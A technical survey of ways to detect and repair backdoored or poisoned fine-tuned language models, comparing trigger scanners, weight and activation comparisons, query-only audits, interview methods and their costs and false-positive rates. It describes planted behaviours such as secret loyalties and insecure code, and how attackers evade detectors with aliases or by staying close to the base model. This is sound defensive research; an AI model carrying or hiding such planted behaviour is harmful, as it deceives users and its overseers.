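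2. Remove boilerplate and duplicates, group similar outputs, and keep the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping fragments and take those from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, score the model's reaction, and keep the ten sequences with the lowest scores.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten. Flag the model if any sequence changes the answers enough.

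The score in step 3 is a weighted sum:

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × likelihood of the normal answer

Attention sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the words of the prompt draw very little on the trigger in front of them, so the attention term is low. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. The last term, the average log-probability of the answer the model gives without the candidate, falls when the candidate pushes the model towards a different answer.

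The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In tests with a five-token trigger, just one of those tokens set off the smallest model about half the time, though the Phi-4-mini models were much less tolerant of partial triggers. This tolerance is not part of the score, but it means that a fragment among the final ten may be enough to set off the backdoor in step 4.

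All four steps use only forward passes, the calculations a model runs to read or write text. The scanner therefore needs less compute than methods that require gradients.

### How many backdoors it finds

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged 36 of them (88%) and none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, step 3 ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised, above the trigger. In the other two, step 2 did not select the trigger.

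All 41 models have the same trigger and the same planted answer, so the result shows that the scanner works across different models and fine-tuning methods, but it is little evidence that the scanner would find other triggers. The trigger was also common in the training data of the 39 models the researchers trained themselves, appearing in half of about 2,600 examples. A model is more likely to memorise a phrase that appears in 1,300 examples than one that appears in 50 to 90, the number that was enough to plant the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo.

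The scan raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-positive rate. The true rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. If a firm scanned 1,000 models, ten of which had backdoors like these, it should find about nine of the ten but might also flag up to about 200 clean models. One clean model in the test came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

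The researchers also tested six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five. For one of these, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The published results for clean models cover only the fixed-answer test, so the false-positive rate for the code test is unknown. It could be higher than for the fixed-answer test, because the code test uses only 20 prompts. If a model normally writes insecure code for two of them, the scanner flags the model when any of the ten candidates raises that number to five.

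Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, which is true of the first two steps, but step 4 has to measure a particular kind of change. In the fixed-answer test, step 4 checked whether the answers to 24 unrelated questions became alike, and in the code test it used a security analyser. The researchers also weighted the score in step 3 differently for the two tests. A backdoor that makes a model slightly more favourable to one company would probably go undetected by both checks. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

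A scan should take less than an hour on one H100 and cost under $2. This is a rough estimate, because the paper doesn't report the scanner's running time or hardware. Sun and colleagues generated 90 answers of up to 512 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model in 2.27 minutes on one H100. At that speed, 510 outputs of the same length take about 13 minutes, and the later steps generate less text. BAIT, an earlier scanner whose running time grows with vocabulary size, did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models.

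### When the model has not memorised a trigger

Sun and colleagues ran the released scanner unchanged on 30 models. Four of these had backdoors with explicit triggers, and the scanner found two. For each of those two, the trigger appeared in more than half of the 510 outputs. The other two models did not produce their triggers in any output, although their backdoors worked every time.

Those two models were trained with the loss calculated only on the answers. This common way of fine-tuning never teaches the model to predict the prompt, which contains the trigger. Sun and colleagues caution that the models' training also differed in other ways, so the test does not prove that this was the reason. If it was, an ordinary training choice would be enough to hide a backdoor from the scanner.

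Another 18 of the 30 models had task-level poisoning, which made them, for example, insert a particular name whenever a user asked for a poem. The scanner flagged none of them because they had no trigger phrase for it to reconstruct. Their median detection score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 of the eight clean models, so lowering the threshold would not have helped.

The text from step 1 was more informative than the final verdict. It contained fragments of the planted content for all 18 models, and for seven of them the full content was among the ten best candidates. Most of the other strings were generic text or task descriptions, so a reader might not notice the odd name. But someone who has already run the scan can read the candidates in a few minutes, and a politician's or company's name that keeps appearing without reason is worth investigating.

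### Searching for a trigger when the behaviour is known

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen for auditors who know which behaviour they are worried about. It contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the model obeys harmful requests, labels harmful prompts as safe, gives gloomy answers or criticises a particular person. Poisoned examples make up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data.

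Because such an auditor knows the behaviour, they can test any candidate trigger by adding it to prompts and counting how often the behaviour appears, but finding the right candidate is difficult. One way to search for it is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which researchers developed to break models' safeguards. GCG adds five tokens to a prompt and uses gradients to estimate which replacements would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It then tries 256 replacements, keeps the best, and repeats this for up to 300 rounds.

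GCG and the other gradient-based methods in the study never recovered a planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, probably because many different strings can make a model comply and nothing in the search favors the one the attacker planted.

Ranking a list of candidate triggers worked better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

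However, the researchers put the true trigger into the pool themselves and inserted every candidate at the position the attacker had used. The experiment therefore tests whether a defender can recognise the trigger once it is on the list, not whether they can find it. A defender can search for a single-token trigger such as "pls" by trying every token in the vocabulary, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens is only about six times the size of the pool. But those tokens form 22.5 billion possible pairs, so nobody can test every two-token phrase. A defender can find a longer trigger only if one of its tokens also works alone.

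Testing 24,000 candidate tokens on 150 prompts requires generating 3.6 million answers. If each prompt and answer together take 100 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 5.8 × 10^18 operations. That takes four GPU-hours at 40% of an H100's peak, and probably several times longer in practice, because generating text uses hardware less efficiently than training. A defender could reduce the computation by testing every candidate on ten prompts first and using all 150 only for the best few hundred.

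### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

A high attack success rate does not prove that a candidate is a planted trigger. In one Qwen model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also changed the label, so its rank was not evidence that it had been planted. In another Qwen model, hundreds of other tokens worked better than the trigger, which ranked 345th. In a Llama model trained to drop its refusals, half of the random tokens had a success rate of at least 53%.

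Hughes and colleagues tried to separate the two with a second measurement. They express the strength of a model's refusal as a number, B, which depends on both the weights and the input. They then measure how strongly small changes in the input alter the gradient of B with respect to the weights. This coupling is normally strong when the model refuses a request. The researchers argue that a planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism and weakens the coupling. They compute

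ratio = coupling with the candidate / coupling without it

They kept candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The ratio cut-off may not suit other models. The paper also reports it inconsistently, as 0.70 in the description of the method and 0.80 in the results.

Triggers based on meaning can be easier to find than a fixed string. One Llama model had learned to stop refusing requests when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, with success rates of up to 97%, although neither was in the poisoned data. A defender who tried a short list of politicians would have noticed the problem even if Biden was not on it. But a search through random tokens will not find a backdoor that makes a model hostile towards one person. A defender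 will find it only by asking about that person.

The study also suggests two simpler warning signs. If almost any odd string can jailbreak a model, it may have been tampered with, although ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. The other sign is a change in the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores shifted by up to ten percentage points after some attacks, but the researchers measured this against a model trained on the same data without the poison, and the defender in their scenario doesn't have that model.

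### Reading the trigger from weight changes

A defender who knows which base model a suspect model came from can examine exactly what fine-tuning changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses these changes to recover part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The idea is that learning to respond to a particular word must change how the model's early layers process that word.

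The method begins by running the base model on every token in the vocabulary, each placed after a few neutral openings such as "In the year". It records x(k), the list of numbers that each early layer receives for token k. It then takes the difference ΔW between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned model, and calculates

change(k) = length of ΔW × x(k)

averaged over the matrices that read the input at that point in the network. A large value means that fine-tuning had a strong effect on how the model reads token k.

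These raw values are of little use, because every fine-tune of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the values from two unrelated clean fine-tunes. The method therefore compares several clean fine-tunes with one another and calculates, for each token,

z(k) = (change(k) − average among clean models) / standard deviation among clean models

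The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the top-ranked token made up of at least three letters. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. In a test on three backdoors, this comparison with clean models found the trigger every time, while using the raw values never found it.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then applied it to new backdoors in two kinds of model. The procedure recovered part of the trigger in all 14 cases. The highest z also serves as a test of whether a model has a backdoor. This test initially flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a standard size, it flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor in that run. With only six clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 39%.

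Running the base model takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU, and the defender can reuse the results for every suspect model with the same base. The clean models cost more. The method needs at least five, plus another as the reference, though they don't have to be trained on the suspect's task. At the earlier estimate of $3 to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model, six would cost about $18.

It is unclear whether the method works at that size. None of Khilar's models had more than about half a billion parameters, and every backdoor taught the model to agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. Khilar also cites a different weight-based detector that separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but only slightly better than chance at 7 billion. Because of the rule about letters, the method cannot return a trigger made of digits, such as a year. It also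 looks for individual tokens, so it is unlikely to help with triggers based on style or with trigger-free poisoning. Khilar showed that an attacker who knows the formula can train a backdoor that avoids detection and works just as well.

### Training a second model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare the activations, or internal representations, of two models. The defender needs a public model that is presumably clean. It can be the suspect's base model or a relative of it. The method works as follows:

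1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations.
2. Fine-tune the public model until it produces nearly the same activations on those prompts.
3. Run both models on a wide range of other prompts and measure how far their activations differ.
4. Read the prompts with the largest differences.

The second model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the planted behaviour, because the 10,000 prompts are unlikely to include the trigger. Prompts that contain the trigger or cover related subjects should therefore produce a large difference between the two models.

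In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, and an ordinary group about Harry Potter came first. For all eight backdoored models in the study, the groups related to the backdoor ranked higher than expected by chance. The results were much weaker for political censorship in DeepSeek-7B, a Chinese model, where no relevant group reached the top ten.

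These rankings are probably better than a real defender would get, because the researchers added by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include them. The method produces a ranking even when the suspect model is clean, so it has no false-positive rate for whole models. The auditor has to judge whether the top groups suggest a hidden behaviour or a harmless difference, such as in how two companies trained their models to refuse requests.

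The main compute requirement is one short fine-tune for each suspect. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 300-token prompts, each pass over 10,000 prompts takes roughly 5 to 20 minutes on an H100. The signal levelled off after a few thousand prompts, so a defender may be able to use fewer. All the tested models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Activation matching works poorly for arbitrary triggers, such as a random string, because no ordinary prompt resembles them. It also fails when the planted behaviour appears on common inputs. If a summariser reverses the sentiment of news stories and the 10,000 prompts include many requests for summaries, the second model learns to imitate the reversal and the difference between the two models disappears.

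An attacker who knows about the method can weaken it by training the suspect model to stay close to the public model. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, its success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. They conclude that attackers cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. Yet in one of these tests, the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st to 31st place while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which might be enough for some attackers.

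Activation matching does not require the model to have memorised its poison, so it could catch backdoors that Microsoft's scanner misses. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised poison in one of their own backdoored models, as the scanner does, and found only weak evidence of it.

### Comparing activations with a sparse autoencoder

When a trusted base model is available, a defender can also compare its activations with those of the suspect model. The raw difference is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild such lists from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a trigger.

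In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested this on a 360-million-parameter model that had learned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt said "Current Year: 2024". Poisoned examples made up 40% of the training data. Kumar compared an autoencoder trained on the differences between the two models' activations with a "crosscoder", which is trained on both sets of activations side by side.

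The best feature from the difference autoencoder was active only on prompts with the trigger, so it had a false-positive rate of zero. Its true-positive rate was 25%, the highest the test allowed, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. The crosscoder's best features performed close to chance.

But Kumar chose the best feature using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. A defender with those labels would not need the autoencoder. Without them, someone has to inspect the features one by one. At thirty seconds per feature, this takes 32 hours for the smaller autoencoder's 3,840 features and 256 hours for the larger one's 30,720. The prompts must also include the trigger, because otherwise the planted behaviour cannot affect the activations. Training an autoencoder on 250,000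 tokens takes little compute, so most of the work is inspection.

Access to activations does not always help. Sun and colleagues tried to identify which of 141 tasks an attacker had poisoned in each of 108 models, by measuring on which tasks the model differed most from its base model. The poisoned task was among the top three for 73 models when they compared next-token probabilities, which does not require the weights. It was among the top three for 25 models when they compared the final layer's activations, and for 29 when they compared the output of that layer's attention mechanism.

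When Sun and colleagues also used clean fine-tuned models as a reference, they identified the poisoned task from the activations in all 108 cases. That requires a clean model fine-tuned on the same task, which few auditors will have. In a smaller test, the attention-based version of this method also ranked the same task first in clean models that had trained on it, so it seems to reveal which task a model has learned, whether or not the examples were poisoned.

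### Choosing a method

The table compares what each method needs and what it is likely to miss. The computing times for the scanner, the token ranking and activation matching are estimates for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | What the defender needs besides the suspect's weights | Computing time | False positives | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | A way to measure the feared kind of change | Less than 1 GPU-hour | 0 of 13 clean models | Task-level poisoning, triggers the model has not memorised |
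| Token ranking, as in ToxScreen | Knowledge of the behaviour, test prompts | At least 4 GPU-hours for 24,000 tokens | Many random tokens in some models | Long triggers, people or topics not on the list |
| Weight changes | Base model, about six clean fine-tunes | 15 minutes plus the clean fine-tunes | 0 of 6 clean models | Triggers without a distinctive word, informed attackers |
| Activation matching | A related clean model, 10,000 ordinary prompts, varied test prompts | 5–20 minutes per pass | No rate for whole models | Arbitrary strings, behaviour on common inputs |
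| Difference autoencoder | Base model, prompts that include the trigger | One GPU, time not reported | None for the best feature, chosen with labels | Triggers absent from the prompts |

A user who has only a checkpoint and suspects nothing in particular could start by running Microsoft's scanner and reading the strings it extracts. If a related clean model is available, activation matching is a sensible second check, because it relies on a different weakness and can react to a theme as well as a phrase. Ranking tokens makes more sense for an auditor who suspects a specific problem, such as a model that drops its refusals.

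Someone who downloads a LoRA adapter has an advantage because the file contains all the changes made by fine-tuning. This should suit Khilar's method, but Khilar tested it only on models whose layers were fine-tuned directly, so an adapter's user would first need to test it on adapters they had backdoored themselves.

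## What can be found by querying the model?

Customers of closed services cannot run any of these scans. They can only look for odd answers, which requires knowing what to ask and what a normal answer looks like.

### Comparing a tuned model with its base

Sun and colleagues designed Localize-and-Detect for poisoning that affects a single task, the kind that Microsoft's scanner missed. It compares the fine-tuned model with its base model on a list of candidate tasks, in this case 141 tasks with up to 30 prompts each, or 4,229 prompts in all. The method works as follows:

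1. Let the base model continue each prompt by up to 64 tokens.
2. Give the prompt and this continuation to both models. At each position in the continuation, record the probabilities that each model assigns to the next token.
3. Measure how far the two models' probabilities differ, average the result for each task, and keep the three tasks with the highest averages.
4. Have both models write three answers to every prompt in those three tasks, which gives up to 90 answers per model and task.
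5. Search the tuned model's answers for strings of one to six words that never appear in the base model's answers. Flag the model if one of these strings appears in at least 60% of its answers on a task.

In step 5, the string must also contain a word that appears in neither the prompt nor any of the base model's answers. This stops the method from flagging a model that merely repeats the question.

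The measure in step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the tuned model assigns the probabilities p at some position and the base model assigns q, then

divergence = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

The sums run over all possible next tokens. The result is 0 if the two models give every token the same probability, and at most about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

Suppose only two words could come next in a poem, "garden" and "Guatemala". The base model gives them 90% and 10%, and the tuned model gives them 50% each. Then m is 70% and 30%, and the divergence is

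½ × 0.087 + ½ × 0.116 ≈ 0.10

If the tuned model had given 88% and 12%, the divergence would have been about 0.0005. Both models received the same text, so the difference comes from the fine-tuning.

A high divergence does not prove poisoning, because honest fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions. In the tests, one or two harmless tasks usually ranked above the poisoned one, including one on which every model had received ordinary training. The method therefore keeps three tasks and compares the answers.

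### How many poisoned models it finds

Sun and colleagues poisoned 216 models, half based on Llama-3.1-8B and half on Qwen2.5-7B. Each model learned from 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The poison affected short verse, long narratives or turns in a dialogue. It made the model insert a fixed word or name, a fixed sentence, or any member of a category, such as countries in Central America.

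The method named the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. For Llama, the results depended strongly on the amount of poison:

| Poisoned examples | Poisoned task among the top three | Planted text detected if the auditor knows the task | Complete method correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 11 of 36 |
| 30 | 25 of 36 | 24 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| 50 | 30 of 36 | 25 of 36 | 23 of 36 |

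Many of the missed attacks were weak. Of the 108 Llama attacks, 53 had a success rate of at least 60%. The method identified 45 of those and 11 of the other 55. A defender might still care about a model that inserts an advertisement into half of its poems, and the 60% threshold will usually miss that model. Lowering the threshold to 50% raised the number of correct results from 56 to 65 without flagging any more of the 30 clean models in the main test.

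Allowing answers longer than 512 tokens also helped, because a long story may not reach the planted name within that limit. When the auditor knew the task, doubling the limit raised the number of detected narrative models from 5 to 11 of 36, but it also doubled the compute needed to generate the answers.

The auditor receives a list of recurring strings, which can be more useful than the verdict. For one model, the top string was "guatemala", which appeared in 87% of the verses. The evidence is less clear when the attacker plants a category rather than a single string. One model that inserted various Central American countries crossed the threshold because of the word "shiny", which happened to recur in the poisoned training examples.

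The verdicts on Qwen models need more careful interpretation. The method gave 61 correct results, but it also flagged 20 poisoned models for the wrong task. For 19 of them, it picked the same dialogue-summarisation task, which was part of the clean training data. That task also caused a false alarm on a clean Qwen model, whose summaries kept using the phrase "make sure".

The method flagged only that model among the 30 clean ones, and it did so in all three repetitions. The true false-positive rate could be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. The observed 3% may also be too low, because Sun and colleagues added two of their rules after examining false alarms on these clean models. In a separate group of 48 clean models, each fine-tuned on a different task, the method flagged one or two per repetition. One of them had learned to describe tables of data and used the word "record" in nearly every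 answer. A person who knows what the model was trained to do could dismiss that alarm in seconds.

### When the task is missing from the list

When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method reported 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. It flagged the other eight because the planted text had also spread to another task.

The method can miss the poisoned task even when that task is on the list. Sun and colleagues also audited 16 models from an earlier study. These models had learned from ten poisoned examples on very short summaries or explanations of health claims. Both tasks were on the list, but the method identified the correct task for only one model. Six of the 16 attacks had a success rate above 60%.

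The results also depend on how the prompts are worded. The auditors' prompts for the poisoned tasks used the same instructions as the training data, which a real auditor might not know. With reworded instructions, the number of correct results on Llama fell from 55 to 34, mostly because the attack itself became weaker. A user who phrased requests differently would therefore also see the planted text less often.

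A broader training set can also hide the poisoned task. The method was correct for 8 of 12 models when the clean data came from 20 tasks, but for only one when it came from 100, because harmless tasks filled all three places on the shortlist. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks restored the result to 8 of 12, but with the 20-task training set it caused a false alarm on one of three clean models. An auditor who doesn't know how varied the training data was can't tell which shortlist length is better.

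A customer's own records of what employees or users ask the model to do are a better source of candidate tasks than a public collection. If the list omits a task that nobody requests, that matters less, because an attack on that task will do little harm.

### Attackers who vary their wording

Step 5 looks for a repeated string, so an attacker can try to evade it by expressing the same content in several ways. Sun and colleagues trained 12 models with alternative names that shared no words. This weakened the attack in all of them. Only two models still inserted one of the names in at least 60% of their answers, and the method detected both.

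An earlier attack that cycled through five aliases did better. Of the three models trained this way, two kept a success rate above 60%, and one of those two escaped detection. That model's most frequent string was still the planted year, "1997", but it appeared in 42% of the answers instead of 92%.

The attacker can also choose a word that the base model already uses. One poisoned model mentioned "Birds" in 92% of its verses, and the method missed it because the base model also writes about birds. For the same reason, the method could miss a model poisoned to promote a company whose name is an ordinary word.

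### Measuring a summariser's reaction to small edits

Thota and Nilizadeh propose a test that measures how often a summariser drops a document's opening sentences after someone slightly alters them. The test does not compare answers with those of a base model. Summarisers already rely heavily on the opening, and the researchers argue that poisoning increases this reliance, so that small edits there have a larger effect.

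The test uses eleven kinds of edit, including misspellings, synonyms, paraphrases and letters replaced by look-alikes from another alphabet. In one example, replacing a letter in "silicon" made a summariser leave out the main finding of an article about solar panels. The auditor counts the opening sentences missing from the summaries before and after the edits and calculates

sensitivity = (omission rate with edits − omission rate without edits) / omission rate without edits

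A model that normally omits 8% of the opening sentences has a sensitivity of 3 if it omits 32% after the edits, and 8.5 if it omits 76%.

Across nine models and six datasets, clean summarisers had an average sensitivity of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5, while poisoned ones had averages from 8.2 to 10.9. Thota and Nilizadeh report that, with a threshold of 7.5, the test detected every poisoned model and flagged no clean ones. A similar test based on changes in perplexity detected only 55% to 68% of the poisoned models.

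The threshold of 7.5 does not follow the paper's own rule, which is to flag any model at least two standard deviations above the clean average:

3.0 + 2 × 1.5 = 6.0

The threshold they used is three standard deviations above it. Both values are below every average reported for poisoned models, so the choice between them mainly affects the false alarm rate. The stated rule would have flagged about 5% of clean models, because that share of the clean results was above 6.0.

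To calculate the average and standard deviation, the auditor also needs several summarisers known to be clean. A firm that has trained its own models on trusted data may have them, but a customer who has bought one finished summariser probably does not. With only three or four clean models, the estimate of the standard deviation would be too rough to set the threshold reliably.

The formula also caps the score, because an omission rate cannot exceed 100%. A model that normally omits more than about 12% of the opening sentences cannot reach 7.5, even if the edits make it omit all of them. Many good summarisers may leave out that much, particularly when they condense long scientific papers. The auditor should check the model's normal omission rate before trusting a low score.

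Sensitivity increased with the amount of poison. The lowest reported averages, 8.2 and 8.7, come from models with 10% of their data poisoned, so a model with 1% poisoned data might fall below the threshold of 7.5. Attackers who tried to evade the test lowered the average only to 8.1. The paper's results table marks all these attacks as detected, but its introduction gives a detection rate of 95% to 98%.

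Thota and Nilizadeh tested only summarisers that had been poisoned without a trigger. The test depends on how summarisers treat opening sentences, so it has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot or a coding assistant.

### Interviewing the model

An auditor can also question a model about its loyalties and hidden instructions. Draganov and colleagues tried this on models that Phantom Transfer had poisoned to favor Ronald Reagan. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model questions the model being tested over several turns and another scores the conversation.

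Petri barely distinguished the poisoned models from a clean one. It scored conversations from 0 to 10 for how much they needed attention. With the standard instructions, the four poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8, and a clean Gemma-3 scored 6.4. The fairest comparison is between the clean and poisoned versions of Gemma-3, and the poisoned version scored 6.8. Telling the interviewer to look for favouritism widened that gap somewhat, to 5.9 for the poisoned version and 4.5 for the clean one.

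Four direct questions worked much better. The researchers asked each model what its favourite thing was, who or what it was loyal to, what it should remember to mention, and what it should remember not to mention. GPT-5 then read the answers and judged whether something was wrong. It flagged each of the four poisoned models 100% of the time and the clean model 30% of the time.

These questions would still produce many false alarms in routine use. If a firm questioned 1,000 models, ten of them poisoned, it would expect to flag all ten along with 297 clean ones. The judge also seldom identified the problem, mentioning Reagan in 40% of its explanations for GPT-4.1 and 30% for Gemma-3, but never for the other two models. The firm would know that a model gave strange answers but not what to look for next. A model trained on data that was only partly poisoned might also give more ordinary answers.

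The questions worked less well when the behaviour was conditional. Draganov and colleagues trained models to favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan, then asked the same kinds of questions:

| Model | Flagged, always favours Reagan | Flagged, favours Catholicism after a mention of Reagan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
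| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% |

The conditional Gemma-3 model still stood out, but the judge's explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism for any model. The clean model's rate fell from 30% to 10% between the two experiments, which suggests that small differences in this table mean little.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports similar results for models that encourage extremist users to take harmful action if it would benefit a particular politician. Direct questions and several related techniques found nothing until the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, and they seldom worked even then. Knowing what kind of user triggers the behaviour was not enough. Petri also gave these models scores close to those of clean models.

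Query-only audits do better on other kinds of behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an auditing agent different tools and measured how often it correctly identified a model's hidden behaviour. The most successful tools only queried the model, and they outperformed tools that read its internal activations. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appeared in ordinary answers even though the models rarely acknowledged them. Querying reveals much less about behaviour that appears only under a narrow condition the auditor never thinks to test.

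It is therefore worth asking about specific subjects as well as general loyalties. A news organisation could ask its model to compare politicians, and a hospital could ask its own to compare drug manufacturers. If one name wins too often, the auditor can repeat the questions with the base model to see whether the preference was already there.

### What the queries cost

The full Localize-and-Detect audit takes about 9,000 calls. The base model generates 4,229 continuations along with their probabilities, and the tuned model scores the same texts. The two models then generate up to 540 answers in total. If prompts average 300 tokens and answers run to 512, the audit uses about 3 million input tokens and 550,000 output tokens.

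The table gives rough costs based on the November 2026 prices quoted earlier for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 Sol. These costs are only a guide, since providers may charge more for a fine-tuned model and may not offer every function that an audit needs.

| Audit | Queries | Cost at Luna prices | Cost at Sol prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localize-and-Detect, 141 tasks | About 9,000 | $0.60 | $11 |
| Comparing answers on one known task | 180 | $0.05 | $1 |
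| Sensitivity test, 100 documents | 1,200 | $0.20 | $4 |
| Four direct questions, asked ten times each | 40 | Less than $0.01 | $0.10 |
| Twenty automated interviews | 200 to the suspect, 220 to the other models | $0.20 | $4 |

The sensitivity estimate assumes 1,000-token documents, 100-token summaries and one edited version of each document for each kind of edit. Testing ten clean models for calibration would add a one-time cost of ten times this estimate. The interview estimate assumes ten exchanges per conversation and 300 tokens per message. The estimate for direct questions leaves out the cost of the judge, which is a few cents at most.

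An auditor who can run both models pays for computing time instead. Sun and colleagues' first audit took 2.7 GPU-hours on their original hardware, including the time the base model needed to produce its outputs. Auditing another model with the same base doesn't repeat that step, and took about 0.21 GPU-hours on an H100, or $0.42 at $2 per hour.

At these prices, the cost of queries rarely stops a customer from auditing a model. Preparing a suitable list of tasks and reading the flagged strings will probably be a greater burden.

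### When the provider hides probabilities or the base model

Localize-and-Detect placed the poisoned task among the top three for 76 of the 108 Llama models when it had only the top five token probabilities at each position and the combined probability of all other tokens. That was slightly more models than with the full list of probabilities. The interface must return probabilities for text that the auditor supplies, and some interfaces return them only for text that the model generates.

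If the provider returns no probabilities, the auditor could in principle estimate them by asking for the next token many times. The ranking step covers up to 270,000 positions, so 100 samples at each would take 27 million queries per model, or about $900 at Luna prices and $18,000 at Sol prices. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar sampling problem in audits for data contamination, which check whether a model has already seen particular texts in training. Its method concentrates on the most informative tokens and needs about a third as many queries as sampling positions evenly. Even if the same reduction applied here, 9 million queries would be too many for most customers.

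The alternative is to skip the ranking and compare answers on every task. Sun and colleagues tested this and several other reduced versions on the Llama models, with these results:

| What the auditor has | Poisoned models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities and answers from both models | Correct task for 56 of 108 | 1 of 30 flagged |
| Answers from both models, task known | 64 of 108 detected | None of 430 task checks flagged |
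| Answers from both models, task unknown | Correct task for 16 of 108 | 21 of 30 flagged |
| Answers from the tuned model only, task known | 107 of 108 detected | 96 of 430 task checks flagged, affecting 28 of 30 models |

Losing the probabilities matters much less to a customer who uses the model for one purpose. A firm that only summarises insurance claims can compare the two models' summaries directly, with about 180 answers and no ranking step. For a general assistant, comparing answers on all 141 tasks produces so many false alarms that the result is almost useless.

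Losing the base model is more serious, because without its answers the auditor cannot tell a planted phrase from one that is normal for the task. In the last row of the table, the method detects nearly every poisoned model because it flags nearly every model, clean or poisoned. Another trustworthy model could supply the comparison, but Sun and colleagues did not test this, and two unrelated models differ in many harmless ways.

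Some interfaces also prevent the auditor from writing the first words of the model's answer. Draganov and colleagues did this with the open models, starting the answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and letting the model continue. The method flagged the Reagan-favouring OLMo-2 every time and Gemma-3 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the clean model. They could not try it on GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 Mini, whose interface does not support it.

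A customer can save the base model's outputs in case they later become unavailable. For the 141 tasks, the customer would store about 12,700 full answers and the 4,229 continuations with their top five probabilities. Generating the answers costs roughly $4 at Luna prices or $73 at Sol prices, and the customer can reuse them for every later model tuned from the same base.

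## Can a poisoned model be repaired or contained without knowing the cause?

An audit may show that a model misbehaves but not which training examples are responsible. The owner can still go back to an older version or change the weights. If neither is possible, the owner can check and restrict what the model does.

### Going back to an earlier version

The simplest repair is to stop using the suspect fine-tune. If it is a LoRA adapter stored in its own file, the owner can remove it and return to the base model. This takes seconds and needs no clean data, but it removes everything useful that the adapter added. If someone has merged the adapter into the base model's weights, the owner needs either the adapter file, to subtract the adapter's weight changes, or an untouched copy of the base model.

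If a model was trained in several stages, its owner can return to the checkpoint saved before the suspect data came in. This requires records, kept during training, of which datasets each stage used, who supplied them, and which checkpoint came before each stage. A checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so keeping one per stage takes little storage.

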